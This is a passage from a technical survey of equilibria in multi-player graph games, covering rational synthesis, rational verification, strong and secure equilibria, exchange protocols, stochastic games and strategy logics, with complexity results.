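For cooperative synthesis, we can reuse the method for finding Nash equilibria. Under the same hypotheses as before, a play is the outcome of a 0-fixed equilibrium if each follower gets at least λ(v) at each of their vertices v on the play, with no requirement at the leader's vertices. The leader still belongs to the coalition that punishes a deviating follower, since σ₀ can include punishments.

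In the variant with payoffs (1, 2), the follower can secure 1 at s by moving to *out*. The play through m to *share* gives the follower 2, so it passes the test. It would fail the test for ordinary Nash equilibria, because the leader gets only 1 and could secure 2 at m.

With yes-or-no objectives, a leader who wins cannot gain by deviating, so cooperative synthesis is the same as the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria in which the leader wins. The two problems differ with mean payoff, but according to Bruyère, Gupta and Schewe proved in 2014 that cooperative synthesis is also NP-complete.

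Non-cooperative synthesis needs a different method. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) shows why with a game on three vertices in a row. The follower owns the first vertex, where play starts, and can stay there or move to the second. The leader owns the second and can stay there or move to the third. The leader wants the play to reach the second vertex, and the follower wants it to reach the third.

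If the leader announces that it will stay at the second vertex forever, the follower cannot win, so staying at the first vertex is a best response, and the leader loses. If the leader instead announces that it will move on to the third vertex, every best response of the follower passes through the second, and both win. The leader gains nothing directly from moving to the third vertex, but without that move the follower has no reason to leave the first.

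What a follower can secure depends on σ₀, so we cannot compute it in advance. For this reason, the problem does not reduce to a zero-sum game in which the leader has to win every play that passes the equilibrium test. In the example, the play that stays at the first vertex forever passes the test, because the follower cannot force a visit to the third vertex against a hostile leader. The leader loses this play and cannot prevent it, so the leader cannot win the zero-sum game. But after the leader has announced the move to the third vertex, the follower *can* force a visit there, and staying is no longer rational.

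For yes-or-no objectives, σ₀ is a solution exactly when, on every play compatible with σ₀ that the leader loses, some losing follower has a winning deviation. This follower must own a vertex where they could leave the play and force a win against the other followers, while the leader continues to follow σ₀. Condurache and colleagues represent σ₀ as an infinite tree with a branch for every way the followers might act, and construct an automaton that accepts the trees that satisfy the condition. The accepted trees are exactly the solutions, so a solution exists if the automaton accepts at least one tree.

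The table gives their results, which include earlier ones for LTL by Fisman and colleagues and by Kupferman and colleagues. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME stand for exponential and doubly exponential time.

| Objective | Cooperative | Non-cooperative | Non-cooperative, fixed number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Büchi | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
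| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial time |
| Parity | NP-complete | In EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | In PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | In EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

With LTL objectives, synthesis against rational followers is no harder than ordinary synthesis, which already takes doubly exponential time. The non-cooperative problem with parity objectives is NP-hard even when the number of players is fixed, so a fast algorithm for zero-sum parity games would not be enough to make it easy.

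Several cases remain open. For parity objectives, the exact complexity of the non-cooperative problem lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME. Brice reports that the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard if the followers instead respond with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and that the best known algorithm then takes doubly exponential time. For mean payoff with several followers, nobody knows whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable, even if the leader must use finite memory. For energy objectives it is undecidable, and for discounted sums it is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem.

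### Verifying a given strategy for the leader

If the leader already has a strategy, the remaining task is to check that it works. Brice's example is a self-driving car that must not kill anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If all other drivers conspired to kill the passenger, the best strategy would be to keep the car locked in a garage. Since most drivers only want to get home, checking the car against drivers who pursue their own goals is more useful.

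Rational verification takes a game, a finite machine for the leader and a threshold t. The problem is to decide whether every 0-fixed equilibrium in which the leader follows the machine gives the leader more than t. Brice considers both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria.

We solve the problem by building the machine into the arena. Each vertex of the new arena pairs a vertex of the old game with a memory state of the machine, and the leader keeps only the moves that the machine selects. The leader now has no choices, so the 0-fixed equilibria of the old game correspond to the ordinary equilibria of the new one. The strategy fails if some equilibrium of the new game gives the leader at most t. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is a constrained existence problem.

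If the machine leaves some moves open, Brice adds a player called Demon who makes these moves and receives a payoff of 0 in every play. Demon can never gain by deviating, so the check covers every strategy the machine permits.

Constrained existence is NP-complete for parity and mean-payoff objectives, so rational verification is coNP-complete for them, whether the equilibria are Nash or subgame-perfect. For energy objectives, both problems are undecidable.

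### Passing the test by leaving no rational response

A requirement that must hold in every equilibrium holds automatically if there are no equilibria. Brice shows how this can let a useless strategy satisfy such a requirement. The earlier mean-payoff game, in which two players cycle between x and y until one of them leaves, has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. We add a leader who owns no vertices and always gets 0. The leader's only strategy is to do nothing. According to the definition, this strategy guarantees the leader more than 1 against every subgame-perfect response, because there is no such response.

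A synthesis algorithm that searches for any strategy that passes the test might choose one that prevents the followers from settling on an equilibrium, a problem Brice calls the temptation of chaos. Such a strategy gives the designer no assurance about what will happen.

Brice fixes this by considering the followers' most rational responses, even if these are not perfectly rational. Let ε be the smallest number for which some profile with the leader's strategy is a 0-fixed ε-SPE, meaning that no follower can gain more than ε by deviating in any subgame. The leader's strategy passes if every such profile gives the leader more than t. In the example, ε is 1, and each follower leaves at once in the corresponding profile. The leader gets 0, so the strategy now passes only if t is negative.

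Among the combinations Brice considers, the repair changes the result only for subgame-perfect responses in mean-payoff games, because in the other cases exact equilibria always exist when the leader uses a finite machine. For mean payoff, Brice proves that a smallest ε exists and has polynomially many digits. An algorithm can find it by binary search, using an NP solver at each step to check whether an ε-SPE exists. It then uses the solver once more to check whether some ε-SPE for this smallest ε gives the leader at most t.

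The repaired problem is complete for P^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by querying an NP solver, where later queries may depend on earlier answers. It is therefore probably harder than the original problem, which is coNP-complete. In the hardness proof, one of the two players can leave the cycle only by entering a game built from a logical formula. That player's payoff there is 2 minus a binary fraction whose digits encode a satisfying assignment, while returning to the cycle would give 2. The smallest ε is therefore the smallest such fraction, and finding its last digit is known to be P^NP-complete.

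In synthesis the problem is worse, because the leader may use unlimited memory, and then even a single follower may have no best response. For example, the follower owns a and can stay there or move to b. The leader owns b and can stay there or go to c and back. The follower gets 1 for each step the token stays at b and 0 for every other step. The leader counts the number of times, k, that the follower stays at a before moving. It then stays at b for k steps, goes to c and back, and repeats this forever.

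The follower's average is then k/(k + 2), which rises with k, but staying at a forever gives 0. The follower can always do better by waiting at a for some other number of steps, so the leader passes every threshold, however low its own payoff is.

Brice presents a similar example as a discounted-sum game, but the effect cannot occur in such games. Discounted sums are continuous, so if longer waits keep raising the follower's payoff, waiting forever is at least as good as any of them. The effect does occur with mean payoff, as in a game by Filiot and colleagues that Bruyère cites. Requiring the leader to use a finite machine rules out the effect for Nash equilibria. Bruyère also cites two proposals that assume one follower who chooses a response within ε of the best. In both, deciding whether the leader can guarantee more than a given average is in NP.

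### Preferences given by automata

Payoffs with infinitely many values are not the only way to leave followers without a best response. In the games of Bruyère and colleagues, an automaton reads two plays side by side and decides whether a player prefers the second. Their results for these games separate the synthesis problems sharply:

- Cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete, like finding an equilibrium.
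- Non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable, even with a single follower.
- Given a finite machine for the leader, it is PSPACE-complete to check whether *some* rational response meets the requirement, and also to check whether *all* of them do.

The undecidability proof uses a version of the Post correspondence problem. Given two codes, L and R, that each translate every letter of an alphabet into a word, the problem is to decide whether there is an infinite sequence of letters that both codes translate into the same infinite text. No algorithm can decide this in general.

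In the game, the leader spells out a sequence of letters one by one. After each letter, the follower can let the leader continue or interrupt and choose L or R. After an interruption, the play runs through the last letter's translation in the chosen code, and the leader then writes an infinite text. The follower has the following preferences:

- Choosing L after the first letter is better than never interrupting.
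- Choosing R after the first letter is better than choosing L after it, provided the texts in the two plays are the same.
- Choosing L one letter earlier is better, and so is choosing R one letter later, provided that in each case the two texts fit together as translations of the same sequence.

If the sequence solves the problem and the leader writes the correct translations, every choice of the follower has a better alternative. A follower who never interrupts would do better to switch to L after the first letter, then to R after the first letter, then to R after the second, and so on without end. If no solution exists, at least one of these switches brings no improvement, and the follower's choice before that switch is a best response.

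The proof sets the leader's preferences so that no play meets the requirement. The leader can therefore succeed only by leaving the follower without a rational response, which is possible exactly when the correspondence problem has a solution. Because this success is vacuous, the proof does not apply if we also require the leader to leave at least one rational response.

With yes-or-no objectives, the leader cannot succeed vacuously, because a follower who wins cannot improve further and the followers have an equilibrium whatever strategy the leader announces. This explains how non-cooperative synthesis can be decidable for parity objectives but undecidable here.

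Since verification is decidable, checking all finite machines one by one still finds a finite-memory solution if there is one.

Verification becomes undecidable when the machine leaves some moves open and we ask whether each strategy it permits has at least one rational response that meets the requirement. The answer is no if the machine permits a strategy whose rational responses all violate the requirement, and finding such a strategy is a non-cooperative synthesis problem. If all rational responses to every permitted strategy must meet the requirement, the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

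### One follower with several goals

Nash equilibrium assumes that each follower decides alone. If the components of the environment coordinate, a single follower with several goals can be a better model. Bruyère calls the resulting problem Stackelberg–Pareto synthesis. After the leader announces σ₀, the follower chooses a Pareto-optimal play compatible with σ₀, meaning that no other compatible play achieves the same goals and at least one more. The leader must win every such play.

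In Bruyère's example, the follower has three goals, and we write 110 if a play achieves the first two but not the third. The follower starts and has three options:

- end the game with 001, where the leader loses;
- end it with 100, where the leader also loses;
- move to a vertex u that the leader owns.

From u, the leader can end the game with 110 and win, or pass the token to the follower. The follower can then end the game with 011, where the leader wins too, or return the token to u. If they pass the token back and forth forever, the result is 010 and the leader loses.

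No memoryless strategy works for the leader. If the leader always ends the game at u, the follower can achieve 110, 100 or 001. Since 110 does not include the third goal, 001 is Pareto-optimal, and the leader loses if the follower chooses it. If the leader always passes the token, 100 is Pareto-optimal because the best alternative, 011, does not include the first goal.

The leader wins by passing the token on the first visit to u and ending the game on the second. The follower can then achieve either of two good results, 011 or 110, but not both, and each bad result is worse than one of these.

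Stackelberg–Pareto synthesis is NEXPTIME-complete for both parity and reachability objectives, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose positive answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time. If the number of goals and the number of priorities are small, it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the arena.

Neither model of the environment, separate followers or a single follower with all their goals, is always more demanding for the leader. Separate followers can reach an equilibrium where all of them fail, although they would all succeed if they changed strategies together. A single follower would never choose that play. But a single follower may sacrifice one goal for another, whereas a separate component that could secure its own goal would not give it up.

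### Followers who avoid dominated strategies

The models above assume that followers know the leader's strategy and, if there are several followers, each other's. A weaker assumption is that no player uses a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against all strategies of the other players and better against some. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

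Removing dominated strategies can make others dominated. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) compares rational synthesis with methods that repeat the elimination until nothing changes. In the seven-vertex game, moving from v₁ to v₄ is dominated because moving to v₃ gives player 1 more whenever the token reaches v₁. At first, neither of player 2's moves dominates the other, since moving to v₁ might give 2 or 0 and moving to v₂ gives 1. Once the move to v₄ is eliminated, moving to v₁ always gives 2, so moving to v₂ becomes dominated. Only profiles 1 and 2 remain, as with subgame-perfect equilibria.

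Assume-admissible synthesis uses only the first round of elimination. It looks for an admissible strategy that meets the component's goal against all admissible strategies of the others. In the game with three vertices in a row, the follower's strategy of staying at the first vertex forever is dominated because it always loses, while moving on wins if the leader continues to the third vertex. An admissible follower therefore moves on at some point, and the leader wins even by staying at the second vertex forever. That strategy failed in non-cooperative synthesis because a follower who knew the leader would stay had no reason to move.

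In the game with *take* and *share*, the leader gets a weaker guarantee under assume-admissible synthesis than under non-cooperative synthesis. With the payoffs (1, 2) at *share*, the follower gets 2 or 0 by moving to m, depending on the leader's choice, and 1 by choosing *out*. Both moves are admissible, so a leader who plans to share cannot rule out that the follower stays out. A binding announcement would guarantee the leader 1, but admissibility does not depend on announcements. Assume-admissible synthesis therefore suits components that cannot inspect each other's programs, while a leader who can make a credible commitment may get a stronger guarantee from non-cooperative synthesis.

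## Deviations by groups, deviations meant to harm, and games with chance

In an example from Brice, two people get the chance to sign a document, one after the other, and they earn money only if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither gains by signing alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium, although both would gain by changing strategy together.

Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium. Once the first person has signed, the second earns money only by signing too, so the first has a reason to sign. This argument requires the second person to see the first signature. If both decide at the same moment, there is no later subgame in which to test the second person's plan, and the equilibrium where neither signs is also subgame-perfect. Ruling it out requires a test that considers deviations by both people at once.

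The single-deviator test also does not account for harm to others. Suppose Alice and Bob are exchanging items. Bob has sent his, and Alice can now send hers or keep it. If her payoff depends only on receiving Bob's item, she gets the same either way, so a profile in which she sends her item is a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium does not protect Bob if Alice would rather cheat him.

### Four stricter tests

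Robert Aumann defined strong equilibria in 1959. A profile is a strong equilibrium if no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. In the signing example, the profile where both players sign is a strong equilibrium, but the one where neither signs is not. In the seven-vertex game, only profiles 1 and 2 are strong, because from either of the other two equilibria both players can change strategies together to reach (2, 2).

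Definitions vary, as Brice notes, and some count a group's deviation as soon as one member gains. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two grim-trigger players cannot both do better if mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. But they could agree that one always defects while the other always cooperates, which benefits the defector. Counting this as a deviation makes sense if the same person owns both components and only cares about one of the payoffs.

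Strong equilibria may not exist, even in short turn-based games. Suppose three players divide ten coins. Each names a division in turn, and a division named by at least two players takes effect. If no two players agree, nobody gets anything. Whatever the outcome, two players can both do better by deviating together. If a division takes effect, someone gets at least four coins, and the other two can name a division that shares those coins between them. Backward induction still finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

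Secure equilibria address deviations meant to harm other players. Each player first maximises their own payoff and, among equally good options, prefers those that lower the payoffs of others. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player can harm another without also harming themselves. The profile in which Alice sends her item is not a secure equilibrium. For games in which players want to reach a target quickly, *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012) shows that exponential space is enough to decide whether a secure equilibrium exists. The proof cuts off the game tree at a suitable depth. The paper also shows that if a secure equilibrium exists, there is one with finite memory.

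*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) combines deviations by groups with deviations meant to harm. A group C has a harmful deviation if its members can change strategies so that none of them loses and at least one player outside C does. A strong secure equilibrium is a profile from which no group has a harmful deviation.

Despite its name, this definition does not imply the others, because it forbids only deviations that harm an outsider and a player may still be able to gain by deviating. All eight profiles in the seven-vertex game satisfy it, including profile 5, where player 2 could get 2 instead of 1 by moving to v₁. The profile where neither person signs also satisfies it. The definition is therefore useful mainly for profiles that already give every player the best possible payoff, where only harm remains to be ruled out.

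Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, limits the size of the groups and treats collusion and faults separately:

- A profile is k-resilient if no group of k players can change strategies so that one of its members gains.
- It is t-immune if no group of t players can, by changing strategies, lower the payoff of anyone outside the group.
- It is a (k, t)-robust equilibrium if it is both.

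A 1-resilient profile is a Nash equilibrium. Immunity applies whatever the deviators' motives are, so it also covers broken machines that harm themselves. Because immunity is demanding, Brenguier also allows a weaker version in which the players who don't deviate may lose up to a fixed amount r.

Brenguier's example is a file server that stores up to two connections. If it serves the second slot only when the first is empty, the client in the first slot can reconnect as soon as the server closes its connection, and the other client never gets a file. If the server checks both slots in each round but accepts any new connection into the second, the first client can overwrite the other client's connection. Checking both slots and refusing a second connection from the same address prevents both deviations. But someone with a laptop and a phone has two addresses, so a designer may also want resilience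 against pairs of clients that deviate together.

| Test | Who may change strategy | What counts against the profile | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | One player | The deviator gains | Components that decide alone |
| Strong | Any group | Every member gains | Signatories who can talk beforehand |
| Secure | One player | The deviator gains, or harms someone at no cost to themselves | Two parties who may want to cheat each other |
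| Strong secure | Any group | An outsider loses and no member does | Exchanges where an intermediary might collude |
| (k, t)-robust | Groups of k, and groups of t | A member of the first group gains, or the second group harms an outsider | Networks with shared ownership and faulty machines |

### Exchange protocols

Brice and colleagues use strong secure equilibria to define safe exchange protocols. Each agent has a condition under which it is wronged, such as sending an item and never receiving one in return. An alliance attacks the protocol if everyone outside the alliance follows the rules, someone outside it is wronged, and no member is. A protocol is safe if no alliance can attack it.

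Suppose each agent's payoff is 0 if it is wronged and 1 otherwise. Then a protocol is safe exactly when every profile it permits is a strong secure equilibrium in which all agents get 1. This follows from the definitions, because an agent who starts with 1 loses payoff exactly when it is wronged.

Two agents cannot exchange items safely on their own, since whoever receives an item first can keep both. The usual remedy is a trusted third party that steps in only after a complaint. In the model, this party counts as wronged whenever anyone else is, so it never joins an attack. A fully hostile agent never counts as wronged, so it can join any alliance.

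The communication network is also an agent that is never wronged, but Brice and colleagues assume that it eventually delivers every message. Without this assumption, the network could deliver Bob's item to Alice and never deliver hers to Bob. The third party could not help Bob, because Alice would already have sent her item.

In one of their protocols, Alice sends her item within 7 time units and Bob sends his within 12. The network should deliver each within 6, so the exchange should take at most 18. Neither agent complains before time 23, so the third party stays idle if both items are sent and delivered on time. If the network is slower, someone may complain unnecessarily, but nobody is wronged.

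The model can also represent an established protocol, due to Zhou and Gollmann, for sending a message so that neither side can later deny it:

1. Alice sends the encrypted message with her signature.
2. Bob returns a signed receipt.
3. Alice sends the signed key.
4. Bob returns a signed receipt for the key.

If the last receipt does not arrive, Alice can give the key to a trusted party before an agreed deadline. That party publishes the key with a confirmation that replaces both Alice's signature on the key and Bob's receipt for it. Alice is wronged if Bob gets his proof and she never gets hers. In LTL this is F(Bob has proof) ∧ G ¬(Alice has proof).

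A vertex of the game records which of eleven possible actions have happened and which of the four agents moves next, so there are at most 2¹¹ · 4 = 8,192 vertices. An earlier verification of the protocol had to specify what each possible coalition must be unable to do. Brice and colleagues point out that those requirements are equivalent to a strong secure equilibrium, which only requires specifying when each agent is wronged.

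Three agents can exchange items without a trusted party if they trade repeatedly and each agent passes on items between the other two. Suppose Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob, and Bob then stops trading with both. Alice gains an item, but Charlie only loses a trading partner. Charlie ends up worse off, so this does not count as an attack. The argument assumes that Alice cannot offer a bribe worth more than Charlie's future trade with Bob, and payoffs of 0 and 1 cannot represent bribes.

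### The deviator game

Brenguier introduced the deviator game for concurrent games in which players see each other's actions. Brice adapted it to turn-based games and strong secure equilibria. In this game, Prover tries to show that an equilibrium with given payoffs xᵢ exists, and Challenger tries to find a harmful deviation. A position (u, D) consists of the current vertex u and the set D of players who have deviated so far.

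1. The game starts at (v₀, ∅).
2. At (u, D), Prover proposes an edge from u to some vertex v.
3. Challenger can accept, which leads to (v, D). Alternatively, Challenger takes another edge, from u to w, which leads to (w, D ∪ {i}), where i is the owner of u.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

If nobody deviates, Challenger wins when the payoffs differ from the given ones or the play violates a further requirement on the outcome. If someone deviates, Challenger wins when every player i in D gets at least xᵢ and some other player j gets less than xⱼ.

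*Prover has a winning strategy if and only if there is a strong secure equilibrium with the given payoffs whose outcome meets the requirement.* Prover's proposals give a move after every history, so they form a strategy profile. Against this profile, a group can bring about exactly the plays in which D contains only members of the group. Challenger can therefore beat the profile exactly when its outcome is wrong or some group has a harmful deviation.

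The three-way exchange is a small example. Alice can trade honestly, so that everyone wins, or ask Charlie to help her cheat. Charlie can refuse, and again everyone wins, or agree. If Charlie agrees, Bob loses whatever he does, but he can carry on trading with Charlie or stop, and if he stops, Charlie loses too. In the plan, Alice trades honestly, Charlie refuses if asked, and Bob stops trading if cheated.

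| Current vertex | D | Prover proposes | Challenger's best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | ∅ | Trade honestly | Ask Charlie for help |
| Charlie's | {Alice} | Refuse | Agree |
| Bob's | {Alice, Charlie} | Stop trading with Charlie | None works |

If Challenger accepts the last proposal, Charlie is in D and loses, so Prover wins. If Challenger makes Bob carry on instead, Bob joins D and also loses, so Prover still wins. Without Bob's option to stop trading, Alice and Charlie could cheat him without harming themselves, and Challenger would win. Even then, the plan would be both a Nash equilibrium and a secure equilibrium, because Alice cannot cheat without Charlie's help and Charlie gets no chance to help if Alice trades honestly.

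Nash equilibria do not require such a record, because everyone but the first deviator keeps following their prescribed strategy, and the zero-sum games that Bruyère describes need only the original arena. With group deviations, a player who should be punishing Alice can turn out to be deviating with her, so the set D can grow. The suspect sets of concurrent games only shrink, whereas D grows, because those games have a single deviator to identify.

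Robust equilibria need only a different winning condition. Prover, whom Brenguier calls Eve, must make sure that

- if D has fewer than k members, nobody gains;
- if D has exactly k members, none of them gains;
- if D has at most t members, nobody outside it loses more than r.

The first condition covers players outside D because a group may include members who do not deviate. With k = 2, a single player can break the agreement by deviating in a way that benefits another player, since the two could have planned it together.

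### What the record costs

The deviator game has up to (|V| + |E|) · 2ⁿ positions, or more than a million copies of the arena for twenty players. However, D can grow at most n times during a play, so an algorithm can treat the part of the game with a fixed D as a separate game and use recursive calls to find out who wins after each exit to a larger set. It needs to store only one such part per level of recursion, and there are at most n + 1 levels, so polynomial space is enough.

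Brice proves that finding a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs is PSPACE-complete for parity objectives. If the payoffs only have to lie within bounds, an algorithm can try every combination within them without using much more space. This bounded version, called the constrained existence problem, is NP-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in parity games. Brenguier proves that finding a (k, t, r)-robust equilibrium in pure strategies is PSPACE-complete for mean payoff.

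Brice's hardness proof uses logical formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "there is an x such that for every y …". One player chooses values for the "there is" variables, and an opponent chooses values for the "for every" variables. Each choice takes the token to a vertex owned by a player who represents the chosen literal. That player can end the game, which makes everybody win, or let it continue. If nobody ends the game, the opponent loses. The players who let it continue all keep their payoffs only if the chosen values satisfy every clause. The first player and the literal players therefore have a harmful deviation exactly when the formula is true.

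If a parity automaton describes each player's objective, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete. Each state of the game must then include every automaton's current state, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Unlike D, these combinations can recur in any order, so the algorithm cannot handle them one at a time.

When the number of players and the number of priorities are both fixed, the problem takes polynomial time in either case. Brice doubted that fixing only the number of players would be enough, because the problem for two players is at least as hard as solving a zero-sum parity game. The 2026 algorithm solves those games in polynomial time, so this reason no longer applies, but the question is still open.

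### When a profile fixes only probabilities

When players toss coins or chance chooses some of the edges, the standard definition of a profitable deviation compares expected payoffs.

Randomising can create new equilibria. In a game modelled on one of Brice's examples, players 1 and 2 can each leave, and if either does, both get 1 and player 3 gets 0. If both stay, player 3 gets 1 and chooses which of the other two gets 2 and which gets 0. No pure equilibrium gives player 3 a payoff of 1, because whichever player would get 0 would leave. If player 3 tosses a fair coin to choose, players 1 and 2 both expect 1, so neither gains by leaving.

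However, chance makes constrained existence undecidable, even if payoffs depend only on which terminal vertex the play reaches. Brice describes two results of Ummels and Wojtczak:

- With chance vertices, the problem is undecidable for payoffs of 0 and 1, whether or not players may randomise.
- Without chance vertices, it is undecidable for more general payoffs if players may randomise.

Brenguier reports that Bouyer, Markey and Stan improved the proof for concurrent games with randomised strategies and rewards only at terminal vertices. They showed that the problem is undecidable with just three players, even without bounds on the payoffs.

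### Storing a counter in a probability

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009) proves the result for pure strategies by turning a program with two counters into a game. Probabilities can serve as the counters, as running totals did in energy games.

In a simplified version, an indifferent player stores the number c by going round a loop c times. In each round the token drops out of the loop with probability 1/2, so it stays in for all c rounds with probability 2⁻ᶜ. If the program then adds 1 to the counter, the player should go round a second loop c′ = c + 1 times, and the equilibrium has to enforce this.

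For this purpose, chance sends the token to the first loop with probability 1/3 and to the second with probability 2/3. Player A wins if the token drops out of the first loop or survives the second. Player B wins whenever A loses. A's probability of winning is

(1/3) · (1 − 2⁻ᶜ) + (2/3) · 2^(−c′) = 1/3 + (1/3) · (2 · 2^(−c′) − 2⁻ᶜ).

This equals 1/3 exactly when c′ = c + 1. Before the token enters either loop, A can leave for another part of the game and win there with probability 1/3, and B can leave and win with probability 2/3. If c′ is larger than c + 1, A does better by leaving, and if it is smaller, B does. In an equilibrium where both stay, the player must have added exactly 1.

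Changing the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 gives similar checks for subtracting 1 from a counter and for leaving it unchanged. A full proof must link these checks so that each stored number agrees with the numbers before and after it. Whether a suitable equilibrium exists then depends on whether the program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

The problem becomes decidable if players may randomise but not use memory. Each strategy then consists of finitely many probabilities, and Brenguier expresses the equilibrium conditions as a formula with these probabilities as unknowns. For robust equilibria with mean payoff, this gives an algorithm that uses exponential space. The problem may also be decidable when there are only two players, which *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2009) describes as plausible.

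### Optimists and pessimists

Expected payoffs are a natural measure if the players repeat a game many times, but less so if they play it once. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, compare a guaranteed $1 with a lottery ticket that pays $40 with probability 1/40. Both have an expected value of $1, but someone who urgently needs a dollar would not choose the ticket. In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, no player can deviate and do better on a measure that reflects their own attitude to risk.

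One such measure is the entropic risk measure,

M_ρ[X] = −(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρX)],

where X is the player's random payoff. A positive ρ gives more weight to bad results and a negative ρ to good ones, and as ρ approaches 0 the measure approaches the expected value. For ρ = 1 the lottery ticket is worth about 3 cents, and for ρ = −1 about $36. Brice and colleagues prove that equilibria for this measure always exist if the rewards at the terminal vertices are not negative, but that constrained existence is still undecidable.

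They therefore consider the two extremes. An extreme pessimist values a strategy profile by the lowest payoff that has positive probability, and an extreme optimist by the highest. The ticket is worth nothing to the pessimist and $40 to the optimist. In the game with player 3's coin toss, two pessimists would leave because each might get 0, while two optimists would stay even if the coin were heavily biased.

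With extreme players, constrained existence is NP-complete. If all the players are optimists, it is P-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Both results also hold when rewards can be negative. If there are no negative rewards, an equilibrium always exists, and finding a memoryless one takes polynomial time.

Extreme players respond only to which payoffs are possible, not to how likely they are. If A and B were extreme, they could not detect a wrong value of c′ from a small change in their chances, so the encoding of counters would fail. A designer can also use these equilibria without knowing the exact probabilities, since only the possible payoffs matter.

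Brice suggests pessimists as a model for systems that must never fail, such as dams, and optimists for hackers who can try again as often as they like. The measure is too coarse for most other components, because a pessimist treats a one-in-a-billion chance of failure the same as a one-in-two chance. A pessimist would refuse almost any real machine if a perfectly safe alternative existed.

### Checking a profile over a finite horizon

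Another way to avoid undecidability is to limit the length of the game and check a given profile instead of searching for one. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies games with chance that stop after F steps, in which every player wants to reach a target. At most a fixed number of players act at the same time, and each player's strategy is a finite machine that may randomise its moves. Backward induction always finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in these games. The input gives F in binary, so forty digits can specify about a trillion steps.

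Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that polynomial space is enough to check subgame perfection, while checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, even in turn-based games. This is surprising because subgame perfection is the stronger condition. They trace the difference to how much of the work can run in parallel.

To check subgame perfection, it is enough to test changes to a single move at every position that some history can reach, as in the argument for backward induction. This test requires computing each player's probability of winning when everyone follows the given profile. With all strategies fixed, one can combine single-step probabilities into probabilities for two steps, then four, then eight, and calculate many of them in parallel. Such calculations can often run in polynomial space even with exponentially many positions.

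Testing single moves everywhere is too strict for a Nash equilibrium. For example, profile 7 of the seven-vertex game fails this test at v₁ although it is a Nash equilibrium. The test must instead find the best that a deviator can achieve from the start. It does this by working backwards from the last step, and each choice depends on the results of the later ones.

This check can be done in polynomial space in games without chance, because a deviation leads to a single play. When the game includes chance, a deviation leads to many possible plays, and the deviator has to consider all of them when choosing the best strategy.

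In the worst case, checking whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium is therefore about as hard as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction. A designer can first check whether the profile is subgame-perfect, since every profile that passes this check is also a Nash equilibrium. A profile that fails may still be a Nash equilibrium.

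## Software for checking and computing equilibria

Several research tools can analyse games with more than two players. The designer describes the components, their goals and the question to be answered in the tool's input language. The tools differ in which equilibria they look for and in what the players can see and remember, so they can give different answers for the same graph.

### Writing the question as a formula

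Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what a group of players can enforce. As *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) explains, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the players in C have a strategy to achieve ψ, whatever the others do. In the seven-vertex game, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ F v₃ is true at v₀ because the two players together can bring the token to v₃. But ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ F v₃ is false because player 1 can move from v₁ to v₄.

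The extended version ATL* allows any LTL formula after the coalition. For turn-based games with parity objectives, this is enough to write down the earlier test for Nash equilibrium outcomes. If γᵢ is player i's goal, a play passes the test when it satisfies

γᵢ ∨ G ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩γᵢ

for every player i, which means that no loser could ever have forced a win.

However, ATL has no names for strategies. Each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ introduces new ones, so a formula cannot directly express that one player switches while the others keep the strategies they had. Strategy Logic (SL) can. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced a first version, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, defined a more general one. It adds three constructs to LTL: ∃x ("there is a strategy x"), ∀x ("for every strategy x") and (i, x) ("player i uses x"). With yes-or-no goals, a Nash equilibrium exists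 if

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ [ (∃y (i, y) γᵢ) → γᵢ ].

The formula means that there are strategies x₁ to xₙ such that, when the players use them, every player i who could achieve their goal by switching to some strategy y already achieves it. The other players keep their strategies because (i, y) replaces only player i's.

If payoffs take finitely many numerical values, we can use one implication per player and threshold. In the seven-vertex game, a player gets at least 2 if F v₃ holds, and at least 1 if F (v₃ ∨ v₅ ∨ v₆) holds. With these implications, profile 5 fails and profile 7 passes, as before.

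This generality makes checking slower. A program can check an ATL formula in polynomial time. Mogavero and colleagues prove that checking SL formulas is decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time, since each alternation between "there is" and "for every" can add an exponential. The Nash formula has only one alternation (∃y acts as "for every" because it stands to the left of the arrow), so specialised methods can be much faster.

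### Properties of some or all equilibria

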